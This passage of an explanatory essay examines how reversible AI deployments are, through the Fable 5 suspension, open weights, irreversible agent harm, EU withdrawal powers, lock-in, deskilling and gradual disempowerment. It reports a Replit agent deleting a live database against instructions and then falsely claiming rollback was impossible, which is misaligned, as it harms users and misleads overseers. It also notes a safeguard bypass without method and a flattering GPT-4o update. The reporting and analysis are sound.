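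Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company offered it only to trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 has several layers of safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help someone carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic had also begun with a form of staged release. It introduced Mythos to an exclusive group earlier in the year, before offering Fable to everyone (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

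The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, because it feared that hostile users could do the same. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known case in which the United States used such powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

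The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well. Checking nationality at login would not have fully solved the problem. The National Law Review points out that many companies build a model into their own software, where a foreign employee may use it without logging in to Anthropic's service. A supplier that could separate its users by nationality could withdraw a model from fewer of them, but it would first have to collect identity documents from a very large number of people.

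Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such techniques, so treating one narrow bypass as sufficient grounds for a recall would force developers to stop releasing new frontier models. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted them to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

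The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter, so most of the public evidence about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it was minor. There is also a case for stopping first and investigating afterwards. Anthropic considers the underlying model better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. An official who hears that someone has got past one safeguard cannot know at once whether the others will hold. The damage from a successful attack might also last much longer than a suspension, which can end within weeks.

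The strength of that case depends on how often such alarms are false. Suppose a suspension costs users 100 million euros, and a serious bypass would cause 5 billion euros in damage if the model stayed available. Suspending is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 50 is serious. If minor bypasses turn up in every new model, the share of serious alarms could easily be lower than that.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones, about 99 per cent of the requests it blocks would be harmless. To reduce the inconvenience, Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and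 tells the user.

Opus 4.8 was also the obvious fallback during the suspension, since the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. The order reached the company on a Friday at 5:21 p.m. US Eastern time, which was 11:21 p.m. in central Europe. A health service that used Fable 5 to sort patients would have needed a tested backup ready to take over immediately. The National Law Review warned companies to check which model their systems call and what happens when it is unavailable, especially if those systems adopt the newest model automatically. A second American supplier would also have worked that night, but a wider order from the same government could have covered it too.

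Anthropic also noted that neither developers nor governments had an agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has started to draft one that scores each bypass on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. Such a score could be the trigger in a staged release. But the companies drafting the standard would lose money from any suspension, so a government may want to set the threshold itself.

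### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 on the day of the order because its customers never had a copy of the weights. A developer cannot withdraw a model this way once its weights are open. Paul Roetzer made this point about the GPT-4o update in a comment published by the Marketing AI Institute, saying that nobody could have rolled the update back if the model had been open.

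The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it. If 1,000 hospitals run a faulty model and half of those still using it switch each week, about 60 will still be using it after four weeks. Anyone who prefers the old version for its weaknesses can keep it indefinitely. People who hold the weights can also train the model to ignore its safeguards, and can run it without the classifiers that a hosted service uses.

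Publishing the weights nevertheless makes a model more reversible for the people who use it. A hospital with its own copy can return to the exact version it tested at any time, whereas the supplier of a hosted model may change or retire it at will. An export order, price rise or failure at the developer's data centre cannot take that copy away. If the health service kept an open model on its own machines as a backup, it could keep sorting patients during an event like the June suspension, though it would have to buy the machines and employ people to run them.

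Supporters of open weights also argue that independent researchers can examine a published model more thoroughly than a hosted one and find faults that its developer missed. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, so patients' records can stay inside the hospital. Small companies can build on the model without a competitor's permission, which gives buyers more suppliers. But if most of those companies build on the same open model, they will share its flaws, as the regional systems with a common base model did.

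How much danger a release adds depends on what people can already get elsewhere. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used this kind of comparison when it advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them for the time being. Anthropic made a similar comparison in its own defence. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report, and it belongs to a series whose developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes its weights. Withdrawing a hosted model achieves little if an open model already offers the same dangerous ability, but it achieves much more if no other available model does.

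A developer can also first release a model as a hosted service and publish the weights a year later if nothing serious has happened. The developer can then still withdraw the model during the period when people know least about it. However, the evidence from that year only shows how people used the model with its safeguards in place. Before publishing the weights, the developer would also need to test what the model can do once someone has removed those safeguards.

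### Harm that nobody can undo

A rollback can prevent further harm but cannot reverse permanent harm. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that when harm is irreversible, neither reviewing an agent's actions nor being able to undo them can substitute for prevention. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

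They adapt a formula that banks use for losses on loans:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

If an agent takes T steps and has a chance h of doing something harmful at each one, the probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. Reach, which Nagaraj and Lee call the blast radius, is how much the agent can affect, such as the number of records it can change.

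Suppose the health service has an agent that tidies patient records. It takes 100 steps a session, with a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of starting a wrong deletion, so about 1 per cent of sessions go wrong. A wrong deletion would remove all 500 records the agent can reach, and each lost record costs 1,000 euros. If staff detect 90 per cent of wrong deletions in time and can repair 80 per cent of those, ψ is 0.72 and the expected harm is about 1,400 euros a session. Without a backup, repair is impossible, so ψ is zero and the expected harm is about 5,000 euros a session, even if staff detect every wrong deletion. Removing the agent's permission to delete would reduce this harm to zero.

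Doubling the number of steps nearly doubles the probability of a harmful action. Nagaraj and Lee write that it more than doubles, but that does not follow from their formula. Multiplying the averages of the three factors can understate the risk, because an attacker may raise the chance of a harmful action, extend the agent's reach and hide the evidence at the same time. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the averages.

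The main result concerns the worst cases. Nagaraj and Lee judge an agent by its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of sessions, and suppose that an institution will accept at most 2,500 dollars. In their example, about 0.6 per cent of sessions include an irreversible catastrophe that costs at least 50,000 dollars. Out of 1,000 sessions, the worst ten therefore include about six catastrophes, and the average loss across those ten is at least 30,000 dollars. In general, when catastrophes occur in fewer than 1 per cent of sessions,

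expected shortfall ≥ θ × p / 0.01

where θ is the minimum cost of a catastrophe and p is its probability per session. Review and repair can remove all the other losses, but this amount remains. In the cheapest acceptable arrangement that Nagaraj and Lee found, prevention removed about 99 per cent of the catastrophic harm. A designer can apply the formula before building anything, since it needs only θ, p and the limit.

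The conclusion rests largely on the assumption that neither review nor the ability to undo has any effect on a catastrophe. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that whether this holds depends on how an operator has arranged its controls. If reviewers could block some catastrophic actions before they happened, the remaining loss would fall in proportion. In the simulation, catastrophes alone produced an expected shortfall of about 148,000 dollars, so reviewers would have to block more than 98 per cent of them to meet the limit. That is demanding, but a person who must approve each deletion might achieve it. Nagaraj and Lee would probably call this prevention, because they count separate authorisation outside the agent's control as preventive. In practice, their result favours checks before an irreversible action over checks afterwards.

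They also assume that limiting what an agent can reach does not make a catastrophe smaller. This is reasonable for a leaked password that opens every system, but not for deleted records. An agent that can reach only 50 records cannot destroy 500, and in the health service example this limit alone would reduce the expected harm from 5,000 euros to 500. The boundaries of a modular system can therefore reduce irreversible harm even when they don't prevent it.

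Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, and they describe estimating real ones as the main unsolved problem. The limit can also be too lenient. If each catastrophe costs exactly 50,000 dollars, an agent that causes one every 2,000 sessions would just meet the limit, but at a million sessions a year it would cause 500 irreversible catastrophes. An operator with that much traffic also needs a limit on the number of catastrophes per year.

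An incident in July 2025 shows how much recovery depends on preparation. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then said that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it recovered the data.

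The loss was reversible, but only because a way to restore the database existed before the agent deleted it. Lemkin's instruction was not prevention in Nagaraj and Lee's sense, because the agent still had permission to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate the databases that developers experiment on from the live ones, which is a preventive boundary. The false report about the rollback is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of whether its mistakes can be undone.

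Staged release helps detect harm and limit its spread, but it does not prevent the first cases. If a harm occurs once per million user-days and each case causes 10 million euros of permanent damage, even a three-day release to 1 per cent of users (100,000 people) has an expected cost of 3 million euros. Before the first stage begins, the developer should look for a way to prevent the harm.

### Legal powers to withdraw a model

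Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to take a general-purpose AI model off the EU market. Its AI Office can demand documents from the model's provider and carry out its own evaluation. Under *Article 93*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission can then request that the provider comply with its ordinary duties, reduce a serious systemic risk found by the evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider first, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.

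A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above 500 million euros. At a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine is 600 million.

The AI Office first used its new powers on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office sent some developers questions about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. These were requests for information, which are several steps short of a withdrawal.

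Staffing may limit how often the Commission reaches that stage. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a thorough evaluation took six people three months, the unit could complete at most 24 a year, and developers may update their models more often than that.

The European procedure is closer than the American order of 12 June to the process that Anthropic asked for. It gives the provider a chance to respond, and the law lists the measures in advance, but it is also likely to be slower. A two-month procedure is adequate for a model that affects its users gradually, but not for one that criminals are using to break into hospitals. A law could combine the two approaches by allowing an immediate suspension that lapses after, say, 14 days unless the regulator publishes its evidence.

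A withdrawal order also has limited effect on open weights. Under the AI Act, withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, and recalling it means disabling it or getting it back from those who already have it. A developer can stop distributing open weights but cannot retrieve or disable the copies people have already downloaded.

National authorities, not the AI Office, oversee most other AI systems. The AI Act classes systems that sort emergency patients as high-risk, so the health service's system would fall under stricter rules. But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Until then, the health service will have to set most of its own conditions for stopping the system.

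Regulators have also taken AI out of use under older laws. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built with customers' pictures. These powers depend on how a company obtained or used data, so they may not apply to a model that is dangerous for other reasons. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that US lawmakers have proposed requiring developers to be able to suspend or shut down their models when severe risks arise.

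Article 93 does not set a notice period for a model's customers, and the American order gave them no notice. The health service could ask its supplier to commit by contract to giving as much warning as the law allows and to keeping an older model available. It should still rehearse for a withdrawal that comes without warning, preferably outside working hours.

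## How dependence removes the way back

The health service could have a working backup today and lose it over the next five years without anyone deciding to give it up. Nurses who stop sorting patients get out of practice, new nurses never learn, and programmers connect more of the service's software to the model. By then, the supplier could still restore last month's version within an hour, but the service could no longer manage without a model.

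### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his account of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

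Suppose abandoning the model would cost the health service 2 million euros in the first year, and this cost doubles every year as more work depends on the model. Suppose also that the model has a side effect, and if the service keeps using the model, the damage will exceed the model's benefits by 10 million euros. Managers who discover this in the third year should abandon the model, because that would cost only 8 million. In the fourth year it would cost 16 million, so they would keep the model and put up with the damage. They could avoid this by finding the side effect sooner or by slowing the growth in the cost of abandoning the model. If that cost rose by half each year instead of doubling, it would be less than 7 million in the fourth year.

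Much of Collingridge's advice concerns how hard it is to abandon a technology. He studied nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and found four marks of an inflexible technology: large units, long lead times, high capital cost and dependence on special infrastructure. A country that orders one huge power station may wait ten years to learn that the design was a mistake, and by then it has spent the whole budget. If it orders a hundred small generators, it can stop after the first five. Collingridge accepted that this flexibility sacrifices economies of scale.

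Collingridge's four marks don't cover the dependence that builds up in people's skills and working habits, which is the kind most buyers of AI should worry about. A large AI data centre has all four marks, but a hospital that rents a hosted model by the month needs no building and little capital, and can start within days. By those marks, the hospital should find it easy to leave, even if its staff have come to rely on the model.

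Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. To be safe, planners assume that demand will grow quickly and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers use the extra power, which seems to confirm the forecast. The health service could do the same by buying enough capacity for 20 per cent more patients. Because the model answers at once, people start asking about complaints they would once have ignored, and demand rises as forecast. Going back to sorting by hand would then take about 250 nurses a day instead of 210.

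Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge did not explain how to identify the people a technology affects or how to give them influence over decisions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later article on the dilemma, argues that some risks are harder to manage than others, including those that depend on how people respond to an innovation and those that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. AI poses both kinds of risk. The article recommends assessing knowledge of a risk separately from the power to control it, since a service may fully understand a harm it cannot stop, or be able to stop a system whose effects it barely understands.

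### How an early lead becomes permanent

A technology can become hard to leave even if nobody has built anything large. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Each purchase makes the chosen technology more useful to later buyers, for example because more people know how to use it:

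value to a buyer = the buyer's own preference + r × number of earlier adopters

For example, suppose that before anyone has bought either sorting system, half of all hospitals value system A at 10 points and system B at 8, while the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each hospital that adopts a system raises that system's value to later buyers by 0.5 points. Once A is more than four adopters ahead, a hospital that initially preferred B will choose A, because A's lead adds more than the 2 points the hospital loses by not choosing B.

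| Hospital | Prefers | Chooses | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 |
| 2 | A | A | 2 |
| 3 | B | B | 1 |
| 4 | A | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | A | 3 |
| 6 | B | B | 2 |
| 7 | A | A | 3 |
| 8 | A | A | 4 |
| 9 | A | A | 5 |
| 10 | B | A | 6 |

The tenth hospital prefers B but chooses A, because A is now worth 11.5 to it and B only 11. Every later hospital will also choose A. If the first nine had arrived with the opposite preferences, B would have won the whole market. Each system wins half the time, and it takes 25 hospitals on average for one of them to win.

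The worse system can also win. If the hospitals that prefer B value it at 11 instead of 10, B is better on average. Those hospitals now choose A only when it has a lead of seven, while the others still choose B when it has a lead of five. A still wins about 42 per cent of the time (5/12).

After A has won a hundred more customers, a hospital that switched to B alone would lose about 50 points of accumulated benefit. A regulator who wants to keep both systems available therefore has to act early or make the benefits less exclusive to one system. If hospitals used common record formats and shared their test results, most of what one learned about A would also help users of B. If only 0.1 of each adopter's 0.5 stayed with the chosen system, and preferences were unchanged, a system would need a lead of 21 hospitals, which takes about 440 adoptions on average.

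The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with a bad technology. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that nobody had shown that the QWERTY keyboard, the most famous supposed case, was worse than its rival. They also noted that a company with a much better product can profit by helping customers switch. Language models accept ordinary text, which makes them easier to swap than most software. The value of r is probably low for someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters, and much higher for a hospital that has built its procedures around one model's answers.

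### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Some of the best-known evidence that people lose skills after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that at the end of 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas.

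After the AI system arrived, the centres used it for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. If lost skill caused this drop of 6 percentage points, about 60 more patients in every 1,000 would go home with an undetected adenoma. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

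The fall may have other causes. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI. The centres also performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the original 28.4 per cent. This could mean that the system made up for only part of a loss of skill, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether skills would recover with practice.

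Students can fail to acquire a skill in the first place. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Over four mathematics sessions, some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and some with only their books and notes. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

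| Practised with | Score in practice, compared with no AI | Score in the exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so asking users whether they still have a skill is a poor way to find out. The version with hints avoided almost all of the harm, so the tool's design made a large difference. But the experiment covered only one school, and the exam came soon after the practice. It also studied beginners who relied on AI while learning, which is different from losing a skill after years of use.

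*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar effect among working programmers. In the experiment, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The assistant did not make its users significantly faster. Those who asked it for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code. The research came from Anthropic, which sells such assistants and had no commercial reason to exaggerate the harm.

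A refresher course may restore a nurse's old skill, but nurses who never learned to sort patients by hand need the full training. If a tenth of the health service's nurses leave each year and their replacements learn only to use the model, then after seven years fewer than half of the nurses will ever have sorted patients by hand (0.9^7 is 48 per cent). The service's emergency plan could still list the same number of nurses.

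### Four weeks without ChatGPT

A sudden loss of access to AI shows what people can still do without it. At the end of March 2023, an order from the Italian data protection authority took ChatGPT offline in Italy. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, in a sample of more than 8,000 people. They found that the Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, so the total loss was about one day's work.

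Some of the recovery came from people bypassing the ban. Italians searched more for tools that hide a user's location and made more use of Tor, a network that does the same. The study therefore partly measured how fast people could regain access, which makes it weaker evidence of how fast they could relearn to work without AI.

The result also changed when Kreitmeir and Raschky gathered more data. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covered more than 36,000 users. After losing ChatGPT, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. An organisation that used the first paper as a forecast would have planned for a short, sharp fall in everyone's productivity.

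Both papers concern a product that was four months old at the time. Nearly everyone who used it had learned to program without it, and few companies had built it into their procedures. A month without AI in 2026 would affect programmers who have worked with it for years, including some who have never done the job without it.

### Users who want the old model back

People can also become attached to a particular model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day the company promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

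On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced a second attempt to retire GPT-4o, and it removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week would be about 800,000 people. The percentage understates demand because people with free accounts could not choose the model.

GPT-4o had also received the flattering update of April 2025. In November of that year, seven lawsuits in California alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had contributed to suicides and delusions. A model that pleases its users too much may therefore be one of the hardest to withdraw, even when there is a strong case for withdrawing it. Protests like those of August 2025 lower q, the chance in the health service example that managers withdraw a flawed model, even when the developer can remove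 the model in minutes.

In the six months between the two attempts, OpenAI made its newer models warmer and gave users more control over how the models respond. This probably made the second withdrawal easier, but it may also have shifted people's attachment to the newer models. Withdrawing a model gradually can also reduce the distress of losing it. If 5,000 lonely patients talk to a health service's assistant every night, the service should arrange for staff to call them before it switches the assistant off.

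### Replacing a supplier in wartime

An organisation can also become dependent on a supplier through its software and contracts, as the US military found in 2026. Until shortly before then, Anthropic had provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, Manson and Eastland report in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk*. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for all lawful purposes. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using the company's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and US forces relied on Claude in the campaign.

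The department missed its deadline by more than a month. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

Accounts of the change conflict. Michael said all the work on Maven, the platform the military uses to organise intelligence, had moved months earlier. But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites several people familiar with the matter who said the department was still using Claude for intelligence and for operations against Iran a week before the October announcement, and that Maven was one of the main places where officials used it. Lauren Kahn, a former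 defence official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that such models are "not just plug and play".

Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said in October that replacing Anthropic's models had not affected operations (Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir has an interest in showing that customers can change models on its platform without trouble, and nobody has published measurements of the military's work before and after the change. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Sankar said the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

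The Pentagon left its supplier in a little over seven months, during a war, with several capable alternatives on the market and a great deal of money. It did not become less dependent on AI; like France when EDF changed its type of reactor, it reversed its choice of product but kept the larger commitment. Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, by contrast, expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, according to Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026).

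The law remained unsettled after the software had changed. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that a California judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in its challenge to broader federal restrictions, but that an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk on 25 September, by two votes to one. The appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models still face legal risk and disruption.

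Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will have new suppliers, newly trained staff and little reason to repeat the work of changing suppliers to return to Anthropic.

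### A supplier that decides to leave

The supplier can also end the relationship. SpaceX bought the company behind the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop providing its models through Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the final day and said it would not supply newer models, including Astra, in the meantime. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, given its experience with Elon Musk's other companies.

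OpenAI could end Cursor's access to its models because the contract let it cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed hands, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To End Cursor Model Access After SpaceX Acquisition*. Cursor's customers had no say in the sale or the contract. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed.

Cursor was well prepared for the loss because it already offered models from several developers. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of its users' traffic and that the two companies were discussing a solution. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Developers would also be able to keep using OpenAI's models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's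 clouds, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

Some customers can depend heavily on OpenAI even when the average share is 5 per cent. If one customer in 20 sends all its requests to OpenAI and the others send none, the average is 5 per cent, but that customer has to replace everything. The small share also reflects choices users made long before the notice. If Cursor had offered only OpenAI's models, 76 days would have been a short time to find another developer and retest the whole product.

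A buyer can usefully compare the notice it would get with the time it would need to leave. A service that needed 30 weeks to move, roughly as long as the Pentagon took, but got 11 weeks' notice would need another way to cover the remaining 19 weeks. When the US government suspended Fable 5, customers got no notice. The health service should therefore time a real transfer of some of its work to a second supplier, and ask for a contract that gives notice at least as long as the transfer took.

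### Small steps that add up

These cases each concern one product or organisation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that whole societies could lose the ability to go back through many small changes, each of which looks sensible and reversible. Their argument doesn't depend on an AI system seizing power or deceiving anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore strike, refuse an order or take their money elsewhere. If AI does most of this work more cheaply, those who run companies and governments will have less reason to take account of everyone else. For example, a state that raises 60 per cent of its revenue from income tax needs its citizens to be healthy and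 employed. If taxes on a few AI companies come to supply most of the budget, it needs this less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that rely on oil revenue.

When people lose influence in one area, they are also less able to resist losing it in others. Companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and a government that relies on those companies' systems is less able to regulate them. Competition makes it hard for any one company or country to hold back from adopting AI. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence over the future.

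The five-region health service shows how steps that are reversible one at a time can become irreversible together. Each region needs about 42 nurses a day to sort its patients by hand. Suppose that 60 experienced nurses elsewhere in the country are willing to return to this work, and nursing schools can train 30 more a year. Any region that adopts AI can easily go back if it is the only one doing so, and each truthfully told its board that it could reverse its decision. But if a flaw forces all five to go back at once, they need 210 nurses and can find only 60. Training the other 150 takes five years.

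In a comment on the paper, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could easily make each AI system do what its user intends. He thought people could ask their systems where events were heading and use their help to prevent a loss of control. He was more worried that a small group of people would use AI to take power, which calls for different precautions.

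The disagreement depends largely on whether good advice is enough to overcome competition. An honest AI adviser might tell each regional manager that the region saves money by letting its nurses go, but that the country will regret it if every region does the same. A manager acting alone would still save money by letting them go. But the adviser could also help the five managers draft an agreement that each region will keep some nurses, and the national service could enforce it. No such authority exists between rival countries, so the argument of Kulveit and colleagues is stronger there. But their argument assumes that AI will be able to replace people in nearly every role, and the paper does not estimate how likely the process is or how fast it would happen.

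People still own property and can vote, and critics may reasonably argue that these rights protect them even if nobody needs their labour. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that such rights last only as long as institutions respect them. Pensions offer evidence for both sides. Many democracies support large numbers of people who no longer work, but current workers have a reason to maintain that support because they expect to retire one day.

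### Keeping a way back

The most direct remedy is to keep some people doing the work. If the health service sends a random 5 per cent of its patients to nurses, those 500 patients a day take about 83 hours, which is work for ten nurses. Rotating the job among 210 nurses who otherwise work elsewhere in the service would give each of them a day's practice about every 20 working days. At 60,000 euros per nurse, this costs about 600,000 euros a year, well below the 4 million that, in the earlier example, the service could justify spending on the ability to go back. Comparing the nurses' decisions with the model's would also help reveal faults. The arrangement still fails if the wards cannot spare the other 200 nurses in an emergency.

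Regular practice has to cover the skills people are most likely to lose. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand, even if they seldom did so. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, nurses may remember how to fill in the sorting form long after they have lost the ability to notice an unusual heart attack. Drills should therefore include difficult cases and be done without the model's suggestions. Some should be unannounced, because staff who have time to prepare can look up what they have forgotten.

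Portable data makes it easier to change suppliers. The service should be able to export its patient records, its instructions to the model and a log of past decisions in a format that another system can read. It also needs its own set of test cases with answers agreed by nurses, because the old supplier has little reason to help it test a rival. Staff will still have to learn which of the new model's answers to distrust, because what they learned about the old model won't transfer.

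Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. A bank must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. It must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must also provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running.

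A similar duty might have led the Pentagon to prepare alternatives earlier, while Anthropic's AI system was still the only one that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. But a transition period does not help if a government orders the supplier to stop at once or the supplier goes bankrupt. A company can also meet a duty to plan with a plan that would not work. The best evidence that an exit plan works is a record of the organisation moving part of its live work to the alternative, including the date, how long the move took and the errors it caused.

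DORA's exit plans cover one firm's departure at a time. In the health service, each of the five regions could submit a convincing plan to hire 42 of the same 60 nurses, but only one plan could succeed if all five needed the nurses in the same week. A regulator would discover this only by adding the plans together.

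## One leading AI project or several

So far, the health service has chosen among models that several developers sell, but it can't control how many developers there are. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and some proposals would merge the Western companies into a single project that works closely with the US government. Everyone who wanted the best Western models would then depend on one source.

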